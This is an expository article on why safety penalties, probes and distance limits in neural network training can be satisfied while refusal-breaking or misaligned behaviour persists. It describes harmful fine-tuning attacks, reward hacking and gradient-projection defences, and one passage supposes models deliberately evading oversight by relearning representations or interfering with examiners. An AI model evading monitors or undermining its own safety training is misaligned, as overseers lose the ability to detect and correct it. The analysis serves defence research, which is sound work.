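# When Training Satisfies a Safety Penalty Without Removing the Behaviour It Targets

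## What a penalty measures and what it leaves free

Training a neural network, such as the language model behind a chat assistant, adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs score well on some measure. Developers who want to prevent or remove an unwanted behaviour often add a penalty to that measure, a term that worsens the score when some quantity moves the wrong way. For example, a company that adapts a chat model to a customer's data might penalise distance from the original weights, assuming that a model close to the original will still refuse dangerous requests. Training can keep that distance small and still produce a model that complies with them. Whether it does depends on what the penalty computes and which changes to the model leave that number unchanged.

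### Training with a penalty

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. Training also needs a loss, a single number that is high when the network does its task badly. The standard training procedure, gradient descent, calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The list of these responses is called the gradient. The procedure then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply, and repeats. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the step. Gradient descent uses no information beyond the loss and its gradient at the current weights.

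With a penalty, the loss becomes

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty,

where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. In weight decay, a familiar case, the penalty is the sum of the squares of all the weights. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the consequence: the gradient gains a term 2λW, where W stands for the weights, so every step pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size. A penalty influences training only through a term of this kind. Along any direction in which the penalty has no slope, it exerts no pull.

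Safety penalties usually keep a model close to a reference model, a frozen copy, by penalising departure from it. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) studies emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed dataset, such as code with hidden vulnerabilities. One of its defences adds a term to the training loss equal to λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs of the model in training depart from those of the original. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to give answers that a learned reward model scores highly, typically includes a similar term. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the model may exploit errors in the reward model without this term.

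Each of these terms measures a distance between weights or between outputs, taken on particular inputs. The developer cares about something else, such as whether the model refuses dangerous requests or gives sound advice on every subject. Circumvention occurs when training lowers the penalty but the unwanted behaviour or information persists in a form the penalty does not register. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that neither a lower penalty nor the failure of a particular detector establishes that the behaviour has gone.

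### Activations, probes and concept directions

Some penalties act on quantities inside the network. For a given input, each layer of a language model produces a vector of numbers, called its activation, which becomes the next layer's input. An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers often find that a concept such as harmfulness corresponds, at least roughly, to one direction in that space.

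A common way to estimate a concept direction is to average the activations over examples with the concept and subtract the average over examples without it. This is called a difference of means. Kaczér and colleagues use it to obtain a direction for an "evil" persona, comparing answers to the same questions generated under a system prompt that asks for evil behaviour and under one that asks for helpfulness. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept from activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Its coefficients also define a direction, which may differ from the difference of means because training chooses the coefficients that best separate the examples. Refitting a probe means training it again on the changed model, and a refitted probe can detect a concept that the original probe misses.

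A penalty on a concept direction measures one number for each activation, its component along that direction. In a 4,096-dimensional space, it leaves 4,095 independent directions unconstrained.

### An example with two weights

Consider a model with two weights, u₁ and u₂, both starting at zero. Its unwanted behaviour has strength u₁ + u₂. The task loss is (u₁ + u₂ − 1)², so training pushes the behaviour towards 1, as a dataset with harmful examples would. The developer has noticed only u₁ and adds the penalty λu₁² with λ = 9:

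total loss = (u₁ + u₂ − 1)² + 9u₁².

Suppose first that only u₁ can change. The slope of the total loss is 2(u₁ − 1) + 18u₁, which is zero at u₁ = 0.1. The behaviour settles at a tenth of the strength that minimises the task loss, so the penalty appears to work.

Now let both weights move. The penalty's gradient has a component of 18u₁ along u₁ and none along u₂. At the start the task loss pushes both weights up equally. As u₁ grows the penalty pushes it back, while u₂ goes on rising for as long as the behaviour is below 1. With a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent gives these values:

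| Step | u₁ | u₂ | Behaviour | Penalty, 9u₁² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.180 | 0.270 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.253 | 0.335 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.611 | 0.654 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.00001 |

In this example, u₂ is an unmeasured direction, a change to the model that leaves the measured quantity unchanged. Training ends at u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1, with both parts of the loss at zero and the behaviour at full strength. From the second step onwards, every step lowers the penalty and strengthens the behaviour, so a developer who watched only the penalty would see steady improvement.

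The example requires both a task loss that favours the behaviour and an unmeasured direction that can produce it. If the task loss did not depend on u₁ + u₂, nothing would push u₂ upwards, and leaving u₂ out of the penalty would do no harm.

### Why some weight changes cost no KL divergence

The definition of the two-weight penalty leaves out u₂. A penalty on outputs also leaves some directions unmeasured, although it looks much harder to get around because behaviour consists of outputs.

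For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence of P from Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

summed over the outcomes x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, while the trained model does each half the time. The divergence of the trained model from the reference is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. Exchanging P and Q generally gives a different value.

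For a small change Δθ in the weights there is a simpler expression. The divergence is zero at Δθ = 0 and cannot be negative, so it has no slope there, and its leading term is quadratic. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use this standard expansion to analyse how fine-tuning erodes safe behaviour:

KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

with an error that shrinks as the cube of the change. F is the Fisher information matrix. To obtain it, one takes the gradient of the log-probability of an output with respect to the weights, multiplies that vector by its own transpose, and averages over the measured prompts and over outputs drawn from the model. For any weight direction v, the number vᵀFv is therefore the average squared rate at which a move along v changes the log-probability of the model's outputs on those prompts. If a move along v changes none of these probabilities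 to first order, vᵀFv is zero.

The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular weight directions, and the penalty on any step is the sum of the penalties on its components along them. A step of length c along an eigenvector with eigenvalue f has a penalty of ½fc². The penalty in the two-weight example has the same form, with an eigenvalue of 18 along u₁ and 0 along u₂.

The quadratic form is accurate for small changes in language models, at least changes to activations. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared predicted with measured KL in 99 cases across 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

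In trained networks, a few eigenvalues of F are typically large and most are close to zero. Not all of the near-zero directions are routes around a penalty. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) compares a small image classifier with 410,880 weights to a linear version of the same network. The linear version predicted 900 directions of high curvature, and the leading directions of the real network largely agreed with that prediction. Of the remaining 409,980 directions in the linear version, 383,232 leave the output the same on every possible input, so moving along them cannot create a bad output. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it is a change of this sort. The other 26,748 alter the output only along features of the input that hardly vary in the data. A model that has moved along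 one of those directions looks unchanged on the data but can behave differently on inputs where the feature does vary.

The directions to worry about with a KL penalty are those with near-zero eigenvalues on the measured prompts but substantial effects on other prompts. Kühn and Rosenow's count comes from a small network with rescaled inputs, so it does not estimate how many such directions a language model has.

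### Four ways to miss a change

A penalty can miss a change in a direction it doesn't measure, as in the two-weight example. A limit on total distance in the weights also allows such changes, because a model can move a long way around a sphere while staying the same distance from its centre. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) held that distance near 0.9 while the share of responses that a moderation model classed as harmful rose from 8% to 73%.

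A penalty can also include a change in its calculation and still barely increase, because it averages. If the shift from 90% refusal to 50% occurs on one prompt in a thousand and the other prompts stay the same, the average divergence is 0.0005 nats. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) deliberately uses an average limit of this kind to represent fine-tuning that changes a model significantly on some prompts while keeping it close to the original overall. Averaging over outputs has a similar effect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an approximation for a model that matches the reference except that it produces one particular output a small fraction α of the time. If the reference model gives that output a much smaller probability q, the divergence is about α log(α/q). Raising an output's probability from one in a million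 to one in a thousand therefore adds less than 0.01 nats. A penalty that small is reasonable for a harmless quirk but far too low for instructions that could kill people. The penalty grows as q shrinks, so it can still be large for an output that the reference model would practically never produce.

A penalty may be measured on the wrong inputs. The Fisher matrix and the KL divergence are averages over a set of prompts. Springer and colleagues show, under idealised assumptions, that the loss of a safe behaviour equals the divergence on the prompts where that behaviour matters, and these may differ widely from the fine-tuning prompts. Kaczér and colleagues compute their KL term only on the fine-tuning data, although the misalignment they hope to prevent appears on unrelated questions. Their penalty was nonetheless quite effective at preventing it, so mismatched inputs make it possible for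 training to satisfy the penalty and still produce the misalignment, but do not guarantee it.

Finally, a penalty may rest on an outdated estimate. A concept direction or a set of sensitive weight directions describes the model at the time it was computed, and training then changes the model. Springer and colleagues argue that the sensitive directions rotate as the weights move, so a defence built around the initial directions protects only the model as it was at the start. Fel and colleagues recomputed their concept direction every 100 steps in one set of experiments, because a network trained against a fixed direction came to encode the same concept along another.

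These failures can overlap. For instance, a penalty based on an out-of-date concept direction doesn't measure the concept's new direction. But the failures need different fixes. Re-estimating the direction won't help when a penalty gives rare outputs little weight by averaging over all of them, and a penalty that measures only distance in the weights won't improve with better prompts.

### Weak penalties, reward hacking and intent

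Sometimes a behaviour survives only because λ is too small. In the version of the example where only u₁ can move, the behaviour settles at 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.1 at λ = 9 and 0.01 at λ = 99. The penalty measures the remaining behaviour, so a larger λ reduces it. When both weights can move, the behaviour ends at 1 for every positive λ, so raising λ and measuring the behaviour itself is a useful first test. The result may be less clear in a real network, because the penalty partly measures many directions and a larger λ penalises those more heavily.

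Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain why weak penalties are so common. Choosing λ sets a trade-off between the task and the penalty but doesn't specify an acceptable level of the measured quantity, so developers find a workable value by trial and error. In one example, finding a value that set half of a network's weights to zero took seven training runs. For non-negotiable requirements, Ramirez et al. recommend setting an explicit limit and enforcing it, for example with a method that raises λ for as long as the model exceeds the limit. This would fix a weak penalty but wouldn't prevent circumvention, because the end point u₁ = 0, u₂ = 1 satisfies any limit on u₁.

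Reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training reward by means that do not serve its purpose, is closely related to circumvention. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In their example, a cleaning robot's owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores better than cleaning the other two rooms, though it leaves the owner worse off. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. An omission does damage when the omitted part can outweigh the measured part, and the same reasoning applies to penalties. Circumvention differs from reward hacking in that the failure concerns a term added to restrain how the model meets its objective,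 rather than the objective itself. Reward hacking can also be the behaviour that a penalty targets.

Fel and colleagues avoid "obfuscation", an alternative to "circumvention", because it describes how the outcome looks to a monitor and suggests an intent to conceal. They "would rather not lend intentions to backpropagation", the algorithm that computes the gradient. The two-weight model supports their choice, since training brings its penalty to zero even though the model has no representation of the penalty and nothing that could count as a plan. Even when an attacker deliberately supplies harmful training data, as in the attacks that Lu and colleagues consider, the intent is the attacker's and the training itself is ordinary gradient descent.

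Fel and colleagues separately discuss the possibility that models evade oversight deliberately. A model might delete a representation and relearn it later, or interfere with the tools and people that examine it. Showing that this had happened would require evidence from the model's reasoning or actions. A fall in the penalty while the behaviour persists is not enough, because gradient descent on just two numbers can produce the same pattern.

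## Why large networks usually have another route

In the two-weight example, training got round the penalty by using a weight it did not cover. Language models have billions of weights, which suggests that a similar route nearly always exists. Lu and colleagues make this argument about harmful fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a safe model on examples of compliance with dangerous requests. They attribute the failure of existing defences to redundancy, meaning that many combinations of weights produce the same behaviour, so blocking some leaves others open.

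Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The penalty fixes few quantities compared with the number of weights that training can change.
2. Some of the configurations that satisfy the penalty still produce the unwanted behaviour.
3. The training signal rewards that behaviour.
4. Gradient descent reaches such a configuration within the run.

Any of these conditions can fail. If the penalty fixes as many independent quantities as there are trainable weights, the model has no freedom left and can't learn its task either. If no permitted configuration produces the behaviour, the penalty works, and a low value is good evidence that the behaviour has gone. If the training signal doesn't reward the behaviour, a route exists but training doesn't favour it, although the behaviour may still appear as a side effect of learning something else. If gradient descent doesn't find the route in time,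 the penalty appears to work until somebody trains the model for longer.

### Counting the configurations that remain

One linear equation in D weights leaves a solution set with D − 1 dimensions. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, give the example of a model that fits its data whenever its D weights add up to 1. Almost every line through the origin contains a solution, so one could pick a direction at random, adjust only the distance along it and still fit the data perfectly. They also prove that, more generally, a random flat subspace of dimension d almost surely meets a flat solution set of dimension s if d + s is at least the number of weights, and almost surely misses it otherwise.

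The same count applies to penalties. Suppose a penalty fixes k linear quantities and the unwanted behaviour requires m linear conditions. Unless some of these conditions conflict, a configuration that meets all of them exists whenever k + m is no greater than the number of trainable weights. In the two-weight example, k and m are both 1, and exactly one configuration, u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1, meets both conditions. No configuration met both when only u₁ was trainable.

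For a language model, k + m could be in the millions and still be far below the number of weights, and experiments suggest that m is often small. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) introduced a way to estimate m by training a network only within a random subspace and enlarging the subspace until good solutions appear. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, brought the language model RoBERTa to 90% of its full fine-tuning performance on a paraphrase task by training only 200 numbers, projected at random into the full set of weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to bring an 8-billion-parameter model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by training only 13 parameters. Supervised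 training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance, so the number of parameters needed depends on the training signal as well as the task. These experiments tested useful skills rather than safety failures, but complying with a harmful request mostly draws on abilities that a chat model already has, so it would be surprising if learning to comply took far more parameters.

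The count guarantees a solution only for flat sets that extend without limit. Araya and colleagues prove that no random subspace smaller than the whole space is certain to meet a bounded set, just as a line drawn at random across a page can miss a small circle. The harmful configurations within a fixed distance of the original model form a bounded set, so the count can't show that one is still available when training must stay within that distance.

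In practice there tends to be a threshold instead. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021) reports a sharp transition in the probability that a random subspace reaches a given loss as the subspace's dimension grows. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) relates the threshold to the number of directions in which the low-loss region is narrow. The threshold also depends on where the solution lies relative to those directions, so two problems with the same curvature and the same distance to a solution can need different numbers of dimensions. Cheng and colleagues treat separately whether gradient-based training finds the region within a realistic budget. The redundancy argument requires both that a harmful configuration exists and that training reaches it.

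### Three stress tests

Lu and colleagues looked for such configurations by training Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples under three restrictions. Two of the runs used 500 examples and lasted 600 steps. One of these penalised the distance between the current weights and those of the safe model, and the other penalised the distance between the two models' activations across all layers. For comparison, they also trained the model without a penalty on 500 examples from SST-2, a harmless task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

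The third test restricted the updates. Each change to a weight matrix had the form ΔW = BAᵀ, where A was a fixed random vector and B was a trainable vector. Such an update has rank 1 but still leaves considerable freedom. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 adjustable entries, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. Lu and colleagues repeated this test with eight random choices of A.

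The harmful score is the percentage of responses to 1,000 unseen malicious questions that a moderation model classes as harmful.

| Restriction | Measured quantity | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on weight distance | 0.90 at step 60, 0.88 at step 600 | 8 at step 60, 73 at step 600 |
| Penalty on activation drift | About 35 at steps 120 and 480 | 12 at step 120, 59 at step 480 |
| Random rank-1 updates, no penalty | None | Above 65 in all eight trials |

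In the first two tests, the measured quantity barely moved while the behaviour changed completely. Both quantities also stayed lower than in the harmless run, where weight distance exceeded 2. Lu and colleagues conclude that redundancy makes constraints on weights, gradient directions and internal activations ineffective, and they propose anchoring the model's last hidden state instead.

The first two runs also show that the results depend heavily on how long training lasts. A developer who stopped the weight-distance run at step 60 would have seen a harmful score of 8 and might have credited the penalty for it.

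### Why a distance limit fails

A limit on distance permits movement in every direction, but only up to a certain length. It fails if a harmful configuration lies within that distance, and a small enough limit around a safe model excludes all such configurations. A constraint on directions instead leaves some directions free at any length, as the two-weight penalty left u₂ free for every value of λ.

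The weight-distance test therefore shows that safe and harmful models both exist at a distance of about 0.9, but not that every distance limit fails. Lu and colleagues used a soft penalty with a single value of λ, 0.01, and a larger value might have kept the model close enough to stay safe.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, prove that some distance limit must work, at least for a noisy version of the model. They add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and average the safety score over the noise. If this average is p before fine-tuning, then after a move of length r it is at least

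Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The bound holds for any training data, including an attacker's. For the model Qwen2.5-7B they use p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. With those values the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.004, which is more than 200 times smaller than the distance in the stress test. The bound is a worst case and the two experiments used different models, so a workable limit may lie somewhere in between.

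Such a limit might also rule out ordinary fine-tuning. The SST-2 run moved the model more than twice as far as the harmful run did, so a limit loose enough to allow the SST-2 run would also have allowed the harmful one. But nothing in the SST-2 run discouraged large moves, and the model might have learned the same task with a smaller one.

Activation drift has the same weakness. An average distance across layers measures how far the activations moved but not in which direction, so it can't distinguish a change that helps with film reviews from one that removes refusals.

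### What the random subspaces show

Lu and colleagues conclude that harmful directions are everywhere. They reason that a random search would almost certainly fail if these directions were sparse, but all eight trials succeeded, and the resulting updates were nearly perpendicular to one another (cosine similarities below 0.01).

The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow. Suppose a matrix with 4,096 columns had only one harmful direction, an update baᵀ where a and b have length 1. A random vector A of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, along a. By adjusting B, training can produce the update 64bAᵀ, which contains the whole of baᵀ. The rest of the update points in other directions and might do little. Random subspaces could then succeed every time even if each matrix had only one harmful direction. The low cosine similarities don't rule this out, because if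 two updates each have 1/64 of their length along a shared direction, that direction adds only 1/4,096 to their cosine similarity.

In that case, a defence that removed the component along baᵀ from every update would have stopped all eight attacks. No defence was running during the trials, so we can't tell from them whether there is one harmful direction or a great many.

The accompanying proof has a similar gap. It shows that for a random A, the gradient with respect to B is almost surely not zero, so some small step lowers the harmful loss. Lu and colleagues extend this to defences that block k directions because k is much smaller than the number of dimensions. But the extension also requires that part of the harmful gradient lie outside the blocked directions. If the gradient lies entirely within them, training cannot follow any of it, however many other dimensions there are. Lu and colleagues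 acknowledge that the proof guarantees only that a first step is possible. The experiments show that further training restores the behaviour.

Their comparison of existing defences is more direct evidence. Booster, which penalises learning along harmful gradient directions, reduced the average harmful score only from 71 to 62 across four tasks. But Booster doesn't project updates away from a fixed subspace, so projection defences need separate tests.

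### The opposite argument from high dimension

High dimension can also be a reason to expect safety to survive fine-tuning. Suppose that safe behaviour depends on d directions out of n, and that fine-tuning on an unrelated task moves the weights in a random direction. The squared components of a unit vector in that direction add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/n, so the d components that matter add up to d/n on average. With 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is one part in 8 million.

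Springer and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For a random step of length η, the expected loss of safe behaviour is

(η²/2n) × Tr(F),

plus an error of order η³, where Tr(F) is the sum of the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix on the prompts where safety matters. They also show that the squared overlap with any fixed d-dimensional subspace is very likely to be close to d/n when d is large. If all the curvature lies in the sensitive directions and is equal among them, a random step does d/n times as much damage as a step of the same length inside the subspace. The result requires steps small enough for the quadratic approximation and negligible curvature outside the subspace.

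Experiments support the prediction for steps that really are random. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) perturbed four open chat models along random directions and found that each stayed as safe as before within a region around its original weights, which they call a safety basin. Chen and colleagues established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. Across 7 billion weights, that noise adds up to a distance of more than 800. In the stress test, harmful training undid a model's safety at a distance of 0.9. The models differ, and the ways of measuring distance may too, but these differences are unlikely to explain a nearly thousandfold gap.

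Larger random steps cause damage. Peng and colleagues found that safety collapses abruptly at the edge of the basin. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports that a random update as large as a real post-training update cut a model's accuracy on GSM8K from 60% to 5%.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that small random changes to the weights of large pretrained models often improve performance on a particular task, usually at the expense of others, and that such improvements become more common as models grow. This would support the redundancy argument if it means that many models with similar weights behave differently. However, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, matched or exceeded the gains on most reasoning tasks without changing the weights, by adding a random bias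 to the model's output scores. Much of the improvement may therefore come from generating varied answers and selecting among them, so it is weak evidence about how models with similar weights behave.

### Why both arguments appeal to dimension

The redundancy argument is compatible with the random-update theorem. The first is about whether a route exists, and the second is about whether a random update would follow one. Adding weights makes a route more likely to exist but makes a random update less likely to follow it.

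Suppose a model has a million weights and the strength of its unwanted behaviour is their sum divided by 1,000, so that all of them contribute equally. A penalty freezes 1,000 of them. A random step of length 1 typically changes the behaviour by only about 0.001, even with nothing frozen. A step of length 1 along the gradient changes it by 1 with nothing frozen and by 0.9995 using only the unfrozen weights, so the penalty has almost no effect on training directed at the behaviour. If the behaviour instead depended only on the 1,000 frozen weights, the penalty would prevent training from changing it, however many other weights the model had.

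Which argument applies therefore depends on whether training updates resemble random ones, and they don't. Chen and colleagues compared the two by rescaling the weight change from fine-tuning to the same length as random noise. Moving the weights in the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples quickly destroyed safety, while scores for maths, coding and general knowledge held up. The harmful examples came from the same dataset as the safety test, which may exaggerate the effect. Moving in the direction of an official fine-tune of the same model, on data similar to its original training data, had much the same effect as moving in a random direction. The effect of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, fell in between.

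Ordinary fine-tuning updates also have structure. Altaf measured the overlap between the 16 strongest directions of different updates, on a scale from 0 to 1, in two models with up to half a billion parameters. The overlap was 0.26 to 0.54 for repeated runs on the same kind of data, 0.10 to 0.22 for runs on different kinds, and 0.02 to 0.04 for random subspaces. In models for satellite imagery, *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) found that fine-tuning disturbs the dominant directions of the pretrained weights considerably more than random updates of the same size. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B, each trained on different data, largely share a low-dimensional subspace of weights.

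With this structure, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, but fine-tuning doesn't necessarily damage safety, because an update can be far from random and still avoid the sensitive directions. Altaf also found that updates from unrelated datasets shared some directions but had cosine similarities of only 0.001 to 0.006, so they weren't changing the weights in the same way.

With harmful training data, the overlap is easy to explain because unsafe answers lower the loss. Springer and colleagues show that if the gradient has a component c inside the sensitive subspace from the start, the movement within that subspace after a short time t is proportional to ct, and the damage grows with the square of that movement. The damage from harmless data is harder to explain. In their experiments, fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B on 100 school maths problems raised its average harmfulness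 from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, although the same data raised Llama 3.2 3B's score only from 1.11 to 1.38. Springer and colleagues argue that even when such training starts nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can bend its path towards them.

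## Keeping updates orthogonal to safety-critical weights

A developer who knows which weight directions safe behaviour depends on can try to protect them with gradient projection, which removes the component of each training update that lies in those directions. This method has no penalty weight that a developer could set too low. However, Springer and colleagues argue that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss makes the protection temporary. Their theorem doesn't cover projection applied at every step, but projection has other weaknesses.

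### How gradient projection works

The first step is to estimate what to protect. One choice is the safety gradient, meaning the gradient of a loss on harmful prompts paired with safe replies. Another is a safety-sensitive subspace, which several such gradients or the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix can define. At each training step, the procedure computes the task gradient g as usual, subtracts its component in the protected directions and updates the weights with what remains. For a single safety gradient s, the projected gradient is

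g′ = g − ((g·s)/(s·s)) s.

For a subspace it is g − UUᵀg, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

Suppose the protected direction is s = (1, 1) and the task gradient gives an update of (3, 1). The component of that update along s is (2, 2), and subtracting it leaves (1, −1). A small step Δθ in this direction changes the safety loss by about s·Δθ, which is zero.

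The idea comes from continual learning, which trains a network on one task after another while trying to keep it from forgetting earlier ones. Gradient Episodic Memory (2017) stored examples from earlier tasks and used their gradients to constrain new updates. PCGrad (2020) adapted projection to tasks that a network learns together, and applies it only when two gradients conflict. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses projection to protect general abilities while a model learns to be safe. Defences against harmful fine-tuning use it to protect safety while a model learns new tasks.

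### SafeGrad

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers supply. At each step, the method computes one gradient from the customer's data and a safety gradient from 100 trusted examples. If the two conflict, it projects the customer's gradient to make it orthogonal to the safety gradient. It then adds the safety gradient, so the update also trains the model towards safety.

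SafeGrad was tested by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples of film-review classification, of which between 5% and 25% were harmful. The average harmful score was 49.36 with plain fine-tuning, 11.70 with the best competing defence and 4.02 with SafeGrad. SafeGrad's score stayed between 3.3 and 4.4 as the share of harmful examples rose. Its accuracy on the reviews was 93.71%, compared with 94.29% for plain fine-tuning. SafeGrad's average harmful scores on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were 2.92 and 5.78.

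It's unclear how much of this comes from the projection. When a quarter of the data was harmful, the cosine similarity between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient was −0.05, so projection would remove only 0.25% of the gradient's squared length. Even with entirely harmful data, the cosine was −0.16, and projection would remove about 2.6%. Either that small component causes most of the harm, or much of the effect comes from the added safety gradient.

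The reported comparisons suggest that both the projection and the choice of safety loss matter. SafeInstr, an earlier defence, mixes safety examples into the customer's data without any projection. With 20% harmful data, it had a harmful score of 32.7. SafeGrad scored 11.7 with an ordinary training loss on the safety examples, and 4.4 when that loss was replaced by the KL divergence from the original model. But SafeInstr and SafeGrad also weight the safety examples differently, and the smallest weight that Yi and colleagues tried for the added safety gradient was 0.5, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the projection.

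In the KL version, protecting the safety gradient has no effect at the first step, because KL divergence has zero slope at the original weights. There is a direction to protect only after the weights have changed. The Fisher matrix avoids this problem because it describes curvature, which is present from the start.

### Building the projection into the model

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, propose GuardSpace, which constrains the weight update rather than editing gradients. It builds on LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a small addition BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. GuardSpace changes this addition to BAP, where P is a fixed projector. To construct P, the method runs harmful prompts through the original model, records each layer's inputs and finds the directions orthogonal to all of them. P keeps only those directions.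 For any recorded input x, Px is zero, so training B and A can't change the layer's output for x.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned for school maths problems, GuardSpace had a harmful score of 3.6, compared with 14.4 for AsFT, the strongest earlier defence in the comparison. Maths accuracy was 28.0% with GuardSpace and 26.0% with AsFT. Averaged over three tasks, GuardSpace reduced the harmful score from AsFT's 8.13 to 2.40.

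The guarantee covers the recorded inputs, and it extends to other harmful prompts only if their activations lie in the same directions. The method also needs some directions that the recorded activations don't use. If the recorded prompts contain more tokens than the layer has input dimensions, their activations may use every direction at least slightly, and the projector then has to ignore the directions they use least.

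### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues formalise their explanation of the damage from harmless data as the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The Fisher matrix on the safety prompts has a few eigenvalues of at least λ, and the others add up to almost nothing.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The fine-tuning gradient g has almost no component in the few sensitive directions.
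3. **Curvature coupling.** As the model moves along −g, the gradient turns so that later steps do enter the sensitive directions.

The third part involves H, the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. A small step of size η along −g changes the gradient by −ηHg, so Hg describes how the path bends. The condition requires the part of Hg inside the sensitive subspace, weighted by the square root of the Fisher matrix, to have length at least γ.

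A model with two weights shows the consequence. Let y be the sensitive direction, with a safety loss of ½λy², and let the fine-tuning loss be

L = −x − cxy,

with c positive. Its gradient is (−1 − cy, −cx). At the origin this is (−1, 0), so the first step moves only x and looks perfectly safe. Once x is positive the gradient has a component of −cx along y, and the following steps push y up. With c = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first three steps lead to (0.1, 0), (0.2, 0.01) and (0.301, 0.03).

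For small steps, let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. Then x grows at a rate of 1 + cy and y at a rate of cx. Early in training x ≈ t, which gives

y ≈ ct²/2 and safety loss ≈ λc²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16. Springer and colleagues state the same growth for any model that meets the condition, with γ² in place of λc². They suggest this growth explains why some models seem stable for a while and then fail quickly.

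### Why the theorem doesn't cover projection

The theorem describes a model that follows −g, the unmodified gradient, from a starting point where g happens to be nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions. It is a good argument against checking for overlap once and then training normally.

Projection, by contrast, leaves every plain gradient step with a component of exactly zero in a fixed subspace, so the sum of any number of steps also has a zero component there. In the example, the gradient still acquires a component along y as x grows, but projection removes it at each step, so y stays at zero for the whole run, however large c is. Curvature coupling therefore can't defeat a fixed projection by moving the model into the protected subspace.

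Springer and colleagues make an exception for projections that continuously follow the sensitive subspace as it changes. But these projections need to follow it because of changes in the safety loss, which are separate from the bending of the fine-tuning path.

### When the sensitive direction rotates

Changing the example's safety loss to ½λ(y − ax²)² separates the two effects. The loss would approximately take this form if the log-odds of refusing shifted in proportion to y − ax². At the origin, the Fisher matrix is the same as before, and only y appears sensitive. At a positive x, the sensitive direction is (−2ax, 1), so it turns towards the x-axis as training proceeds.

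A projection that still protects the original y direction keeps y at zero and lets x grow to t. The safety loss is then ½λa²t⁴, which is quartic again even though the model has not moved in the protected subspace.

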